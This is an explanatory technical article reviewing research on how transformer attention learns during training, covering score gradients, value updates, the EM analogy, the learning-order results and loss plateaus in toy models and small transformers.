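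Starting with larger scores does not solve the problem. Above the critical value, attention concentrates on a few random positions, and a one-layer model that Giorlandino and Goldt trained from such a start to fill in hidden words failed to learn effectively. The vanishing-gradient result describes only the start of training. The residual stream carries some gradient past the attention layers from the first step, and the resulting changes to the embeddings break the symmetry that the calculation assumes.

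Learning also stops when every value has the same dot product b_ij with u_i, even if the values themselves differ. Every bracket in the formula is then zero, whatever the size of the error. For example, if B occurs twice in a text and a first-layer head computes the same value for both, attending to one occurrence is no better for predicting B than attending to the other.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that the query and key gradients are exactly zero when attention is even and all tokens have the same representation. Token representations can become nearly the same in deep untrained transformers because each attention layer mixes them. Noci and colleagues showed that scaling each layer's contribution in proportion to one over the square root of the number of layers roughly preserves the differences between tokens.

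The gradient shrinks again as the attention weight approaches 1, reaching −0.029 at a weight of 0.97. In practice, learning slows even more if the head's output makes the prediction correct, because the error signal shrinks too. Saturation is more harmful when the head puts nearly all its weight on the wrong position, because the error can remain large while the relevant score's gradient is 19 times smaller than under even attention. Dividing by √d_k helps to avoid this harm early in training.

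### How values change, and the feedback loop

The gradient of a value has no bracket:

∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i a_ij u_i

A descent step therefore changes v_j by −η Σ_i a_ij u_i. Each value moves against the error signals of all the positions that attend to it, weighted by how much each position attends to it. Error signals that point in opposite directions offset each other. If a single position i provides nearly all the attention to j, the step lowers the loss at i by about η a_ij² |u_i|², according to Agarwal and colleagues. For the same error signal, raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.97 makes this reduction 15 times larger.

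The score and value updates reinforce each other. A helpful value receives more attention, which moves it further against the error signal. This makes its b more negative and its score rise faster.

If attention starts out perfectly even, the loop takes one step to start. In the four-position example, suppose the error signal has length 1 and stays fixed, and the scores and values both have a learning rate of 1. After one step, b changes from (−1, 0, 0, 0) to (−1.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). All four values improve equally, so the first one's lead is still 1. But the step also raises the first position's attention weight to 0.30 and lowers the others to 0.23 each. On the next step, the first value therefore improves more than the rest, and its lead grows to 1.07.

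A real head computes its values afresh for each text by applying W_V to the tokens, so training updates W_V rather than the values themselves. W_V accumulates these attention-weighted corrections over all training examples, as Oursland notes. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated the loop in a small simulation with five positions, random inputs and random labels from three classes. Over about 100 steps, attention concentrated on a few positions per query and the loss fell. With random labels, there was nothing to learn beyond the labels themselves, so the simulation illustrates the equations but does not test whether the loop finds useful routes.

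In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) proved what the loop leads to in a simplified model. The model has one freely adjustable score and value vector per position, no queries or keys, and a single fixed target direction. Under logistic loss, the two-class version of the next-token loss, and with equal starting scores, the position whose value is initially best aligned with the target stays ahead, and its attention weight converges to 1, although spreading attention evenly could solve the task as well. The guaranteed convergence is very slow because the accumulated push grows only with the logarithm of training time. With squared loss, the error disappears so quickly that attention concentrates only partly.

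Varre and colleagues attribute the concentration of attention to training the scores and values together, since the softmax alone would not cause it. In their model, a head can come to focus sharply on a position that had only a chance advantage at the start, even if the task doesn't require that focus. Their proof relies on the error signal always pointing along the same direction. A language model trains on many different texts, so a chance advantage in one text may not hold in the others.

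### The comparison with expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard algorithm for clustering data when we don't know which cluster produced each point. The E-step calculates the probability that each cluster produced each point, called the cluster's responsibility for that point. The M-step moves each cluster's centre to the average of the points, weighted by its responsibility for each. The algorithm alternates between the two steps.

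Agarwal and colleagues draw what they call an analogy between attention weights and responsibilities, and between values and cluster centres. Each round of EM is guaranteed not to reduce the likelihood of the data, but they derive no such guarantee for attention. Cluster centres also move towards observed data, while values move against error signals.

Oursland attributes the difference between attention and EM to where the softmax is. When the loss is the log of a sum of exponentials, as in a mixture model, its gradient with respect to each component's distance equals that component's responsibility up to sign, and the match with EM is exact. In attention, the softmax is inside the network, so the score gradient depends on how useful each position is to the prediction relative to the others, instead of how well it fits the data. The value gradient is still weighted by attention exactly as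 in an M-step, but the score gradient has no exact counterpart in the E-step.

Litman instead compares the score gradient to reinforcement learning, with attention weights as the probabilities of choosing each position and −b as the reward. The formula then matches a policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline. In reinforcement learning, the baseline reduces the noise from trying out actions at random. A head mixes all positions at once, so it has no such noise, and the average appears because the attention weights must add up to one.

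Agarwal and colleagues tested whether using the EM view could speed up training. They generated sequences of 2,000 symbols from an alphabet of eight, arranged in a circle. Each symbol repeated with probability 0.3 and otherwise changed, more often to one nearby on the circle. The input at each position was a noisy vector for the previous symbol, and a single head with d_k = 10 had to predict the current one. The standard runs used a learning rate of 0.01 throughout, while the "EM-like" runs used 0.1 for the value weights. They ran each method for 1,000 steps with five random seeds.

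| Measure | Standard | EM-like |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2.058 ± 0.007 | 1.970 ± 0.034 |
| Final accuracy | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| Steps to reach the standard runs' final loss | 1,000 | 430 ± 143 |

These numbers are weak evidence about EM. The EM-like runs calculated all gradients in one pass and applied them together, as the standard runs did, instead of alternating between two steps. The only difference was a tenfold higher learning rate for values. No run used the higher rate, 0.1, for all weights, so the experiment can't show whether values in particular needed the increase. The standard runs had also barely begun to learn. Guessing evenly among eight symbols gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.079, and the theoretical minimum is 1.829. The standard runs covered about 8% of the distance between those two losses, and the EM-like runs about 44%.

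Agarwal and colleagues write that they chose the higher rate because value gradients are typically smaller than routing gradients early in training. Hoffmann and colleagues found the opposite in the first layer of their vision transformers, where the query and key gradients were smaller than the value gradients. Noci and colleagues also found evidence against this in untrained transformers, where query and key gradients shrank with depth while value gradients grew.

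### Architectures without a softmax

The formula for the score gradient is a mathematical identity for softmax attention. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that similar dynamics arise in any architecture with "content-based value routing". Their definition requires the output to be a weighted sum of values, with weights that depend on the content of the positions, lie between 0 and 1, and add up to 1.

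Their main example beyond attention is Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing queries with keys. They write the influence of position j on position i as a product of input-dependent factors. But they do not show that these products are positive or sum to one, so it is unclear whether Mamba meets their definition. Their conjectured formula also does not reduce to the softmax identity, because it multiplies each term by the derivative of the routing weight instead of the derivative of the score, and so includes the weight twice.

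The gradient compares each position with the average because the attention weights sum to one. If a head instead passes each score through a separate sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1 without normalizing across positions, the gradient is a_ij(1 − a_ij) b_ij. A score then rises whenever its own value helps, regardless of the values at other positions. In their simplified model, Varre and colleagues did not see the same concentration with a sigmoid. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models trained with matched compute, and found that softmax heads put a much larger share of their weight on the top position than sigmoid heads did.

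Agarwal and colleagues support the conjecture with results from a companion paper, in which models had to track a hidden state that changed over time. The average error was 0.049 bits for a transformer, 0.031 for Mamba and 0.416 for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. Similar accuracy does not show that the transformer and Mamba learned through similar gradients. The researchers leave the derivation for Mamba to future work, because its gradients must also pass back through every intermediate state.

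## Why heads learn what to copy before where to look

A head can't learn where to attend until some values help the prediction more than others, because until then the score gradient is zero. The OV circuit can start learning what an attended token should add to the prediction while the head still treats all positions alike. Researchers have found that content learning starts before attention learning in recurrent networks, in small transformers and in calculations of the first gradient steps, but this doesn't establish which finishes first.

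### Translation learned under even attention

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) gave an early account of this order in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. They studied LSTM translation models that use a single attention mechanism to look back at the source words. In their account, the model first learns which words are translations of each other from how often they occur in the same sentence pair. Attention then moves to the source words the model can already translate.

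If "Film" is usually in the source sentence when "movie" is in the translation, an even average over the source words contains a little of "Film" each time. Gradient descent can then link the two words without locating either. For a simplified model that only averages word vectors, Snell and colleagues calculated how the probability of translating one word as another changes at the start of training. This change is proportional to the number of times the two words occur together, minus the average of that count over all output words. IBM Model 1, a word-alignment algorithm from 1993, starts from the same table of counts.

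To test the account on real data, they trained each model twice, once normally and once with attention frozen at even weights. They then ranked the source positions by the probability the frozen model assigned to the correct word when it attended only to that position. On three translation datasets, the normal model's most-attended position was in the top 5% of this ranking for 29 to 36% of words, compared with 6 to 7% by chance. A model that never learned where to look therefore partly predicts where a normal model will look, though it misses for most words.

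They also built a task on which word counts are useless. The model had to copy its input, and every input was a rearrangement of the same 40 words. Each word occurred with every other word equally often, so attention spread evenly over the input doesn't reveal which input word should produce which output word. Some of the 20 runs failed to learn this simple task. When each input instead contained 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60, every run succeeded.

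Adding heads made the hard version easier to learn. Snell and colleagues found some starting weights from which a single head learned the task and others from which it failed, then combined eight such heads in one model. The model usually learned the task if at least one head had good starting weights, and was likely to fail if none did. A single head can express the whole task, so the extra heads helped by raising the chance that at least one started with good weights.

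A model that knows the right word for each token may still not learn where to attend. When the model had to output the words in a fixed scrambled order, it always failed, although the word counts were as informative as in the copying task, which it learned within 300 steps. LSTMs attend more easily to a sentence in order. Information also spreads between positions in an LSTM, and after long training under uniform attention, the last position predicted the answer better than the keyword's own position did. The account therefore works best early in training, before much of this spreading has happened.

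### Weights as associative memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, tested whether heads learn what to copy before where to look, using a transformer that learns to continue repeated text. Their training sequences were 256 characters long, and most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's plays. The exceptions were the characters that came after a few trigger characters. Each trigger was followed by the same output character throughout a sequence, but the output characters were chosen anew for each sequence. The model could therefore predict them only by finding an earlier occurrence of the trigger and copying what came next. With a fixed set of triggers, a two-layer transformer got more than 99% of these predictions right from a trigger's second occurrence onward, and a one-layer transformer got about 55% right.

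The researchers described each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors. To store the pairs (u_1, v_1), (u_2, v_2) and so on, the matrix adds up their outer products:

W = Σ_i v_i u_iᵀ

Multiplying W by u_2 gives v_2 times the squared length of u_2, plus each other v_i times u_i · u_2. If the input vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the result is close to v_2. Random unit vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, since their dot products are typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.09 for the 128 dimensions used here.

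From this picture, Bietti and colleagues could list the pairs that each matrix should store. The induction head's QK circuit should pair each trigger with the note "preceded by this trigger", and its output matrix should pair each character the head attends to with a prediction of that same character. They could also measure recall, the share of input vectors for which the correct partner scores highest. To keep the roles separate, they left the embeddings and value matrices at their random starting values and trained one combined query-key matrix per layer.

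They then froze different matrices for the first 300 steps, training only on the outputs of repeated triggers. The query-key matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. When the query-key matrices were frozen instead, the output matrix still learned the correct pairs, but accuracy stayed poor because attention was spread evenly. Once the query-key matrices could train, attention moved to the relevant positions and accuracy became nearly perfect. This shows that attention depended on the output matrix, which makes it better evidence than two learning curves that rise one after the other.

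The output matrix can learn under even attention because the correct character has always appeared earlier in the context. When the answer is k, there is at least one k after an earlier trigger, while other characters are no more common than usual. The average over the context therefore contains slightly more of k's value. One extra occurrence among 256 positions shifts the average by only about 0.004, but this shift occurs in every sequence where k is the answer. The rest of the context varies between sequences, and its effects tend to cancel over batches of 512.

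Bietti and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of the task with unlimited data, that three gradient steps can build the whole circuit. The first step trains the induction head's output matrix, the second its query-key matrix, and the third the query-key matrix of the previous-token head. When they trained all the matrices together, recall in the output matrix again improved early, but the predictions benefited little until attention improved too.

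### A task on which the order is provable

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved that the order matters for a simpler task. The model reads a string of random length over an alphabet of d symbols and must decide whether it contains a target symbol s, which the model has to discover from labelled examples. Half of the strings contain it. A single head attends from an extra token, so it needs just one score α_i and one output weight β_i for each symbol. If γ_i is the total attention weight on all copies of symbol i in the string, the model computes

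f = Σ_i β_i γ_i − 1

The correct answer is +1 if s occurs and −1 otherwise. A model solves the task if β_s = 2, all other output weights are 0, and nearly all attention goes to s whenever it is present.

A head can't learn this task by training only its attention or only its output weights. If attention stays even, one occurrence of the target symbol in a string of 100 changes the average so little that no output weights can detect it reliably. Fixed output weights may suit one target but not another. For example, weights that respond only to symbol 7 can't detect symbol 3, wherever the head attends. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that in both cases the loss stays above a fixed constant for at least one target. Adding heads with fixed attention doesn't help until there are more than roughly √d of them, assuming the output weights stay moderate in size. With d heads, one for each symbol, fixed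 attention is enough.

Taking one attention step first and then fully training the output weights also fails for at least one target. If all output weights start at zero, the attention gradient is zero and the step changes nothing. Otherwise, attention moves, but in a direction that depends on output weights chosen independently of the target.

Training succeeds for every target if the output weights take one step, then the attention scores take one, and then the output weights train until the loss is low. The gradients explain why. At the start, all weights are zero and f = −1 for every string, so the model is wrong only on strings that contain s. The first step raises each β_i in proportion to symbol i's average share of those strings. The average share of s over all strings is 1/d. Half of the strings don't contain s, so its average share of the other half is 2/d. Every other symbol has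 an average share of slightly less than 1/d in the strings that contain s. With 50 symbols, one step of size η sets β_s to 0.040η and every other output weight to 0.0196η.

The attention step then compares each symbol's output weight with the average in the string. In strings that contain s, s has an above-average output weight and f is still too low, so the score of s rises and the other scores fall. Strings without s contribute nothing, because all their symbols have equal output weights. A single step therefore points directly at the target, but it has to be very large. For 50 symbols, a first step of size 20 and a final loss of at most 0.01, the theorem requires an attention step of more than 25,000.

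Ordinary joint training followed the same order. In a run with 50 symbols, the target's output weight rose above the others first. Attention began to move at about step 31 and had almost saturated by step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar then compared training orders on six tasks, starting from random weights. The OR task is to detect whether a string contains at least one of two targets, and the AND task is to detect whether it contains both. The even pairs task is to detect whether the first and last letters of a string match. The in-context bigram task is a simplified version of the one from Bietti and colleagues, with attention to the previous token built in. In the last task, the answer is a number that depends on one of ten positions. The table gives test accuracy, or test loss for the last task, averaged over 50 runs.

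| Training order | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context bigram | Single position (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Attention, output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output, attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
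| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The exception is AND, where training attention alone did as well as the three-phase order. The AND model had four heads, because one head can't express the task, and its attention phases ran for many steps instead of one. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads' random output weights already favoured a target symbol, which gave attention a useful gradient from the start. If so, the order matters less in models with many heads, such as large language models. Snell and colleagues' result with eight heads also supports this.

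### The first steps on ordinary text

These tasks are artificial, but Im and colleagues derived a similar order for an attention-only transformer with all weights trained together on natural text. Their model uses one combined query-key matrix per layer, and in the simplest version of the calculation every matrix starts at zero. The output matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions, can learn from the first step because the residual stream already contains the current token. After s steps with learning rate η, it has grown in proportion to sη.

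The gradient of the value matrix passes back through the output matrix, so it is zero on the first step and proportional to the size of the output matrix afterwards. Over s steps, its updates add up to s(s − 1)η²/2. The query-key gradient depends on both the values and the error signal passed back through the output matrix, so it is proportional to η³, and one step changes the scores by an amount proportional to η⁴. The table shows these growth factors for η = 0.005, the smaller of the two learning rates in the experiments.

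| Steps | Output matrix | Value matrix | Query-key matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.000025 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.000075 | 0.00000000125 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.0011 | 0.00000054 |

Each factor multiplies a different matrix of word statistics, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the differences are large enough to show that attention starts far behind. The query-key factor catches up later because it grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, while the output factor grows linearly.

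For the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on sequences of 200 words, the formal guarantee covers only the first five steps at this learning rate. The close match over 100 passes through the data extends far beyond those steps.

On ordinary text, the model learns what each word predicts before it learns which earlier words to attend to. The output matrix initially stores which word tends to follow which, so "red" raises the probability of "truck" and "ball". The value matrix combines these word pairs with a summary of the words that usually come earlier in the text. Copying, where a word predicts itself, is a special case that needs further training.

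### What attention favours on the way

When attention starts to change during training, it doesn't shift straight to the relevant position. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token from a long context and ignores token positions. It assumes that the decoder, which maps the head's output to a prediction, learns much faster than attention. Its theory therefore can't serve as evidence that the decoder learns first, though Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that training may require this order.

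Under this assumption, attention grows on distinct tokens, which occur with only one possible next token, and shrinks on common tokens such as "the", which occur with many. Among distinct tokens, the more frequent ones gain attention faster. Suppose one distinct token starts with twice as much attention as another. By the time its score has risen by 1, the other token's score has risen by only about 0.12, and the formula gives the first token 4.8 times as much attention as the second.

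This competition slows before one token gets all the attention. As the decoder's predictions improve, the error signal that reaches the scores shrinks, and attention then grows only with the logarithm of training time. The slowdown begins after roughly 2K ln M / η_Y steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M is the vocabulary size and η_Y is the decoder's learning rate. This is about 276 steps when K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 0.5. A faster decoder makes the slowdown start earlier and leaves attention spread over more tokens. Tian and colleagues confirmed both effects in small simulations. In one-layer and three-layer transformers trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, attention in the first layer became concentrated and then stopped changing much, even though the learning rate stayed constant.

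In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, starting with all weights close to zero. Their model has no value matrix, so the head averages the token embeddings directly and an output projection turns the average into a prediction. They did not assume a faster decoder, but attention still starts late because its gradient contains more small factors. The gradient of the embeddings contains one, the output projection. The gradient of the query weights contains five: the key weights, the output projection, and the embeddings three times. If every weight is about 0.01 in size, the first gradient is of order 10⁻² and the second of order 10⁻¹⁰. At exactly zero, all these gradients vanish, but near zero the embeddings and the output projection can reinforce each other's growth long before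 the attention weights grow much.

Training then went through four stages:

1. The embeddings condense, which means that they all come to point in the same direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The model predicts overall token frequencies whatever the input is.
2. The query and key weights begin to reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Attention shifts towards the most frequent token from every position.
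3. The growing attention changes the embeddings in turn. The embedding of the frequent token moves one way and the others move the opposite way, which weakens the preference for the frequent token. Chen and colleagues call this dilution.
4. Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens push their embeddings in a new direction, which lets the model tell these tokens apart.

The cycle then repeats with the next most frequent token. In a simulation of four tokens with frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, attention to the first token rose at every position between steps 350 and 550. Afterwards, the first token still attended to itself, but the other tokens attended to it less. Under the equations, training could get stuck before the fourth stage if the rarer tokens had exactly equal frequencies.

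Chen and colleagues saw similar cycles when they trained the same simple model on natural text. In one WikiText example, attention from the word "continue" spread out, focused on whitespace (the most frequent token), spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. A similar cycle appeared on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Attending to the current word makes sense for a one-layer model that has mostly learned which word follows which. But these examples track a handful of words in one-layer models, so it is unclear how well the cycle describes heads in deep transformers.

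The two theories appear to disagree, since frequent tokens lose attention in Tian and colleagues' model and gain it in Chen and colleagues'. The difference probably comes from what each model has learned before its attention starts to change. Tian and colleagues' decoder has already learned to tell the possible next tokens apart, so a token that occurs with all of them doesn't help predict which one comes next. Chen and colleagues' embeddings encode only token frequencies at that point, so attention can select only by frequency.

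Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, found a related order within the embeddings. When the starting weights are small, each token's embedding first reflects which answers that token tends to go with, regardless of the rest of the context, and later reflects combinations of tokens. In an addition task, the number embeddings first formed an ordered line and later also separated into odd and even. The reason is again the number of small factors, since the influence of each additional context token is multiplied by another small embedding.

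### Attention that starts later but settles earlier

Values can keep changing long after attention appears to have settled. Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks with a known optimal answer and found that the predicted probabilities became more accurate even after attention patterns appeared stable. They propose that a score stops changing once the values a head attends to are equally useful, while the values keep changing as long as any error remains. Saturation would also stop the scores from changing. The patterns were judged stable only by eye, so the attention weights may still have changed slightly.

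This is compatible with the order found in the other studies, which concerns when each part begins to learn. Han and Ghoshdastidar's even-pairs task shows both effects in one joint training run. The output weights led only briefly, then the two parts grew together, and attention saturated before the output weights had finished. The three-phase order also ends with output training, and on several of the tasks the loss remained high until that last phase.

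When the output weights learn first, the training signal that sharpens attention can even weaken. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) describes training a classifier with a fixed share of attention on the relevant part of the input, then calculating how much the loss would fall if that share rose by 0.01. The reduction was smaller when the fixed share was larger, and negligible when it was near 1.

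*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which the outcome depended on how fast the QK circuit learned relative to the OV circuit. In some settings, attention tended to settle at a weight of around 0.4, while in others the incentive to sharpen remained high. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' simulations, in which a faster decoder left attention more spread out. If the output weights learn to make good use of a blurred average, sharpening attention helps less.

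### Upper layers that specialize too early

In a deep model, upper-layer attention patterns can also form early in training, while the lower-layer features they depend on are still changing. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Less Is More* that upper layers in GPT-style models develop sharp attention patterns too soon, and that this makes the final model worse.

An experiment used a 20-layer model with 270 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. In one version, the query and key weights in the upper ten layers had a quarter of their normal learning rate early in training, with everything else unchanged. Their learning rate returned to normal once heads in the lower half of the model had begun to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, or after 12% of training at the latest.

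| Measure | Normal training | Slower upper queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Final perplexity | 26.80 | 26.30 |
| Tokens needed to reach the normal final loss | 2.50 billion | 2.17 billion |
| Point at which upper attention becomes sharp | 3% of training | 20% of training |
| Rise in perplexity without upper queries and keys, at 3% of training | 82.3 | 0.35 |
| The same, at the end of training | 146.1 | 17.4 |

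Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The last two rows show the results when Zhu and colleagues set the upper queries and keys to zero, which spreads upper attention evenly. The normally trained model depended on its upper attention patterns almost from the start. Slower training in general does not explain the improvement, because halving the learning rate for the whole model raised the final perplexity to 31.42.

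The experiment shows that early learning in the upper QK circuits can be too fast, but it does not show why. In the normal run, the lower heads matured and upper attention became sharp at the same checkpoint, 3% of the way through training, so the measurements don't show that upper attention came first. The value weights in the upper layers trained at the normal rate in both versions, so slowing the queries and keys gave the upper heads' own OV circuits a longer head start as well as giving the lower layers more time. Heads also don't always specialize from the bottom up. In Pythia-1.4B, Im and colleagues compared three of the 24 layers and found that heads in layer 13 began to differ from one another sooner than heads in layers 2 and 24.

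The harm also depends on the architecture. In a LLaMA-style model of the same size, slowing the upper queries and keys improved perplexity by only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the difference to gated perceptron layers, which multiply two projections of their input. A feature that is weak in either projection adds little to the product, so these layers write less into the residual stream early in training. Replacing the GPT-style model's ordinary perceptron layers with gated ones cut the improvement from 0.59 to between 0.05 and 0.11. In a GPT-style model with 0.7 billion parameters and ordinary perceptron layers, the improvement was 0.13.

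## Why attention to the right token stalls and then rises quickly

For most of training, a head can put hardly more attention on the relevant position than it did at the start, then quickly move nearly all of its attention there. On a task that depends on that position, the loss hardly falls for a long stretch of training, called a plateau, and then drops steeply. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, built a model simple enough that they could calculate how long the plateau lasts.

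### A model with one relevant token

The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d components of variance 1/d. The target is a fixed linear function of the last vector, y* = W* x_T, so the other T − 1 vectors are noise. The model has one adjustable score a_t per position and one weight matrix W:

y = W Σ_t softmax(a)_t x_t

Training has to find both the position and the matrix W*. The attention scores aren't computed from queries and keys, so d is the dimension of the data, not the head dimension d_k. W has the same function as the OV circuit.

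Zucchet and colleagues assumed squared loss, equal starting scores, W = 0 at the start and infinitely small training steps. Two numbers then describe the whole of training. The score gap Δ is the difference between the last position's score and the others. The alignment w measures how far W has grown in the direction of W*, and its correct value under full attention is √d. The attention weight on the relevant position is

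α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δ))

and the two numbers change over time as

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔ/dt = α(1 − α) [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1)) ]

In the first equation, W learns at a rate proportional to α, because only that share of the average comes from the relevant vector. The second term limits w, because larger weights also amplify the noise. In the second equation, α(1 − α) is the softmax derivative from earlier, and both terms in the bracket contain w, so the gap can't change until W has begun to align with W*. Bietti and colleagues found the same order. Noise slightly speeds up the gap's growth, because moving attention away from the irrelevant positions reduces the noise.

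### How long the plateau lasts

At the start, w and Δ are zero and α is 1/T. For large T and d, the equations near this point reduce to

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δ)

dΔ/dt = λw

with λ = 1/(√d · T). The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δ = cosh(λt) − 1, so w at first grows as λt but the gap only as (λt)²/2. With d = 64 and T = 512, λ is 1/4,096. After 410 units of time, w is 0.1 and the gap is 0.005.

In the same approximation, the loss has fallen by a fraction λ sinh(2λt) of its starting value. Setting this fraction equal to a threshold ε gives the escape time

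t_ε ≈ (√d · T / 2) ln(ε √d · T)

The square root covers only d. Zucchet and colleagues used ε = 0.8, so the plateau ends when the loss reaches a fifth of its starting value. For d = 64 and T = 512, the formula gives about 16,600 time units, and doubling T multiplies this by about 2.2. (Their appendix has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which would give 18,000.)

In simulations of the full equations, the plateau ends much sooner. Its length follows 1.51 T^0.99 d^0.49, or about 5,600 units for the same example. The exponents confirm that the time grows in proportion to T and to the square root of d, but the linear formula overestimates the time threefold because it extends the linear equations far beyond the range where they hold. At 16,600 units, those equations would give a score gap of about 28.

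A better estimate accounts for the attention weight growing exponentially with the gap. While α is small, it is about e^Δ/T, and the equations become dw/dt = λe^Δ and dΔ/dt = λwe^Δ. Dividing the second by the first gives Δ = w²/2. The time to reach any value of w is √d · T multiplied by the area under the curve e^(−w²/2) from 0 to w. The total area under the curve for positive w is √(π/2), or about 1.25, so attention starts to rise quickly after about 1.25 √d · T, or 5,100 units in the example. This estimate has no logarithm, which agrees with the fitted exponents.

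| Time | w | Score gap | Attention on the relevant position | Loss relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| 4,900 | 2 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.993 |
| 5,120 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.150 | 0.891 |

During the first two-thirds of the plateau, attention to the relevant position rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. Over the last 220 units in the table, it rises tenfold. The equations do not change at that point. The feedback loop between values and scores runs throughout, but its effect shows in the loss only when α is no longer tiny. Such a jump is not necessarily a phase transition in the physicist's sense, although *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives one for softmax attention on a copying task.

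The two equations also describe less idealized training. Zucchet and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent from random weights, with T and d both set to 256 and batches of 32 sequences. The loss, attention and alignment stayed close to the predicted curves across five random seeds.

### Repetition in the data

Zucchet and colleagues studied two kinds of repetition, which Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues illustrate with the Harry Potter books in conference slides for *The emergence of sparse attention*. The name "Harry Potter" appears many times within a chapter, and it appears more often than "Sirius Black" across the books.

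To model repetition within a context, the researchers put the relevant vector at B positions instead of one. Together, those positions start with B/T of the attention weight, so the escape time depends on T/B instead of T. In simulations, the length of the plateau was proportional to B^-0.99, so two copies roughly halved it.

For repetition across samples, they replaced the relevant vector with the same special vector in a fraction p of the sequences. W learns quickly what to do with this vector, which gives the scores a useful gradient early. Attention then shifts to the relevant position in every sequence, and W learns the remaining directions faster too. The calculated plateau length is proportional to

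√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, a repetition probability of 0.2 shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.8, and a probability of 0.4 shortens it by a factor of 3.3. This held in simulations even when the test data contained no repetition. But the benefit is temporary, because once attention has shifted, W takes longer to learn the directions that the repeated vector doesn't cover.

### From the toy model to transformers

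Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers with ordinary attention on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant position changed from sequence to sequence and an extra input number marked it. The models had two layers with four heads each, no layer normalization, and the Adam optimizer. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply, but with different exponents.

They also tested associative recall, which an induction head can solve. The model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to output the matching value. For "Y I A X U R Z Y C A Z", the answer is Y. These models had four layers with four heads each, and the plateau ended when accuracy reached 5%.

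| Model and task | Exponent of data dimension | Exponent of context length |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| One layer and one head, plain gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| One layer and one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Associative recall | 0.79 (vocabulary size) | 2.25 (number of pairs) |

In the transformers, the dimension of the data has a much larger effect than the toy model predicts. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam ended the plateau almost a hundred times sooner than plain gradient descent. Keeping the relevant position fixed roughly halved the exponent of context length, from 0.58 to 0.29, because the model could then find the position without using the marker. The theory predicts the direction of each effect, but its exponents don't apply to the transformers.

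In associative recall, the plateau's length grows with the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau almost five times longer. Doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times longer. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for pairs is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns jointly, and each adds to the exponent. They did not test this explanation, though attention in both layers sharpened at the same time.

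Repetition within a context made recall emerge up to about four times sooner, and repetition across samples about twice as soon. Repetition also led to overfitting. If the query occurs two or more times among the pairs, a model can answer by picking the most frequent value without matching any keys. This strategy fails on lists without repetition, so when there was too much repetition, training loss fell quickly but test accuracy was lower. For some heavily repeated data, test accuracy began to recover late in training, probably because a few training lists still contained no repetition.

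### Supplying the attention pattern

If slow attention learning causes the plateau, giving a model the right attention pattern should remove it. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this with a one-layer, one-head transformer on a moving-sum task. The input is 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The model must repeat the first number, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every output after the first depends on two particular input positions.

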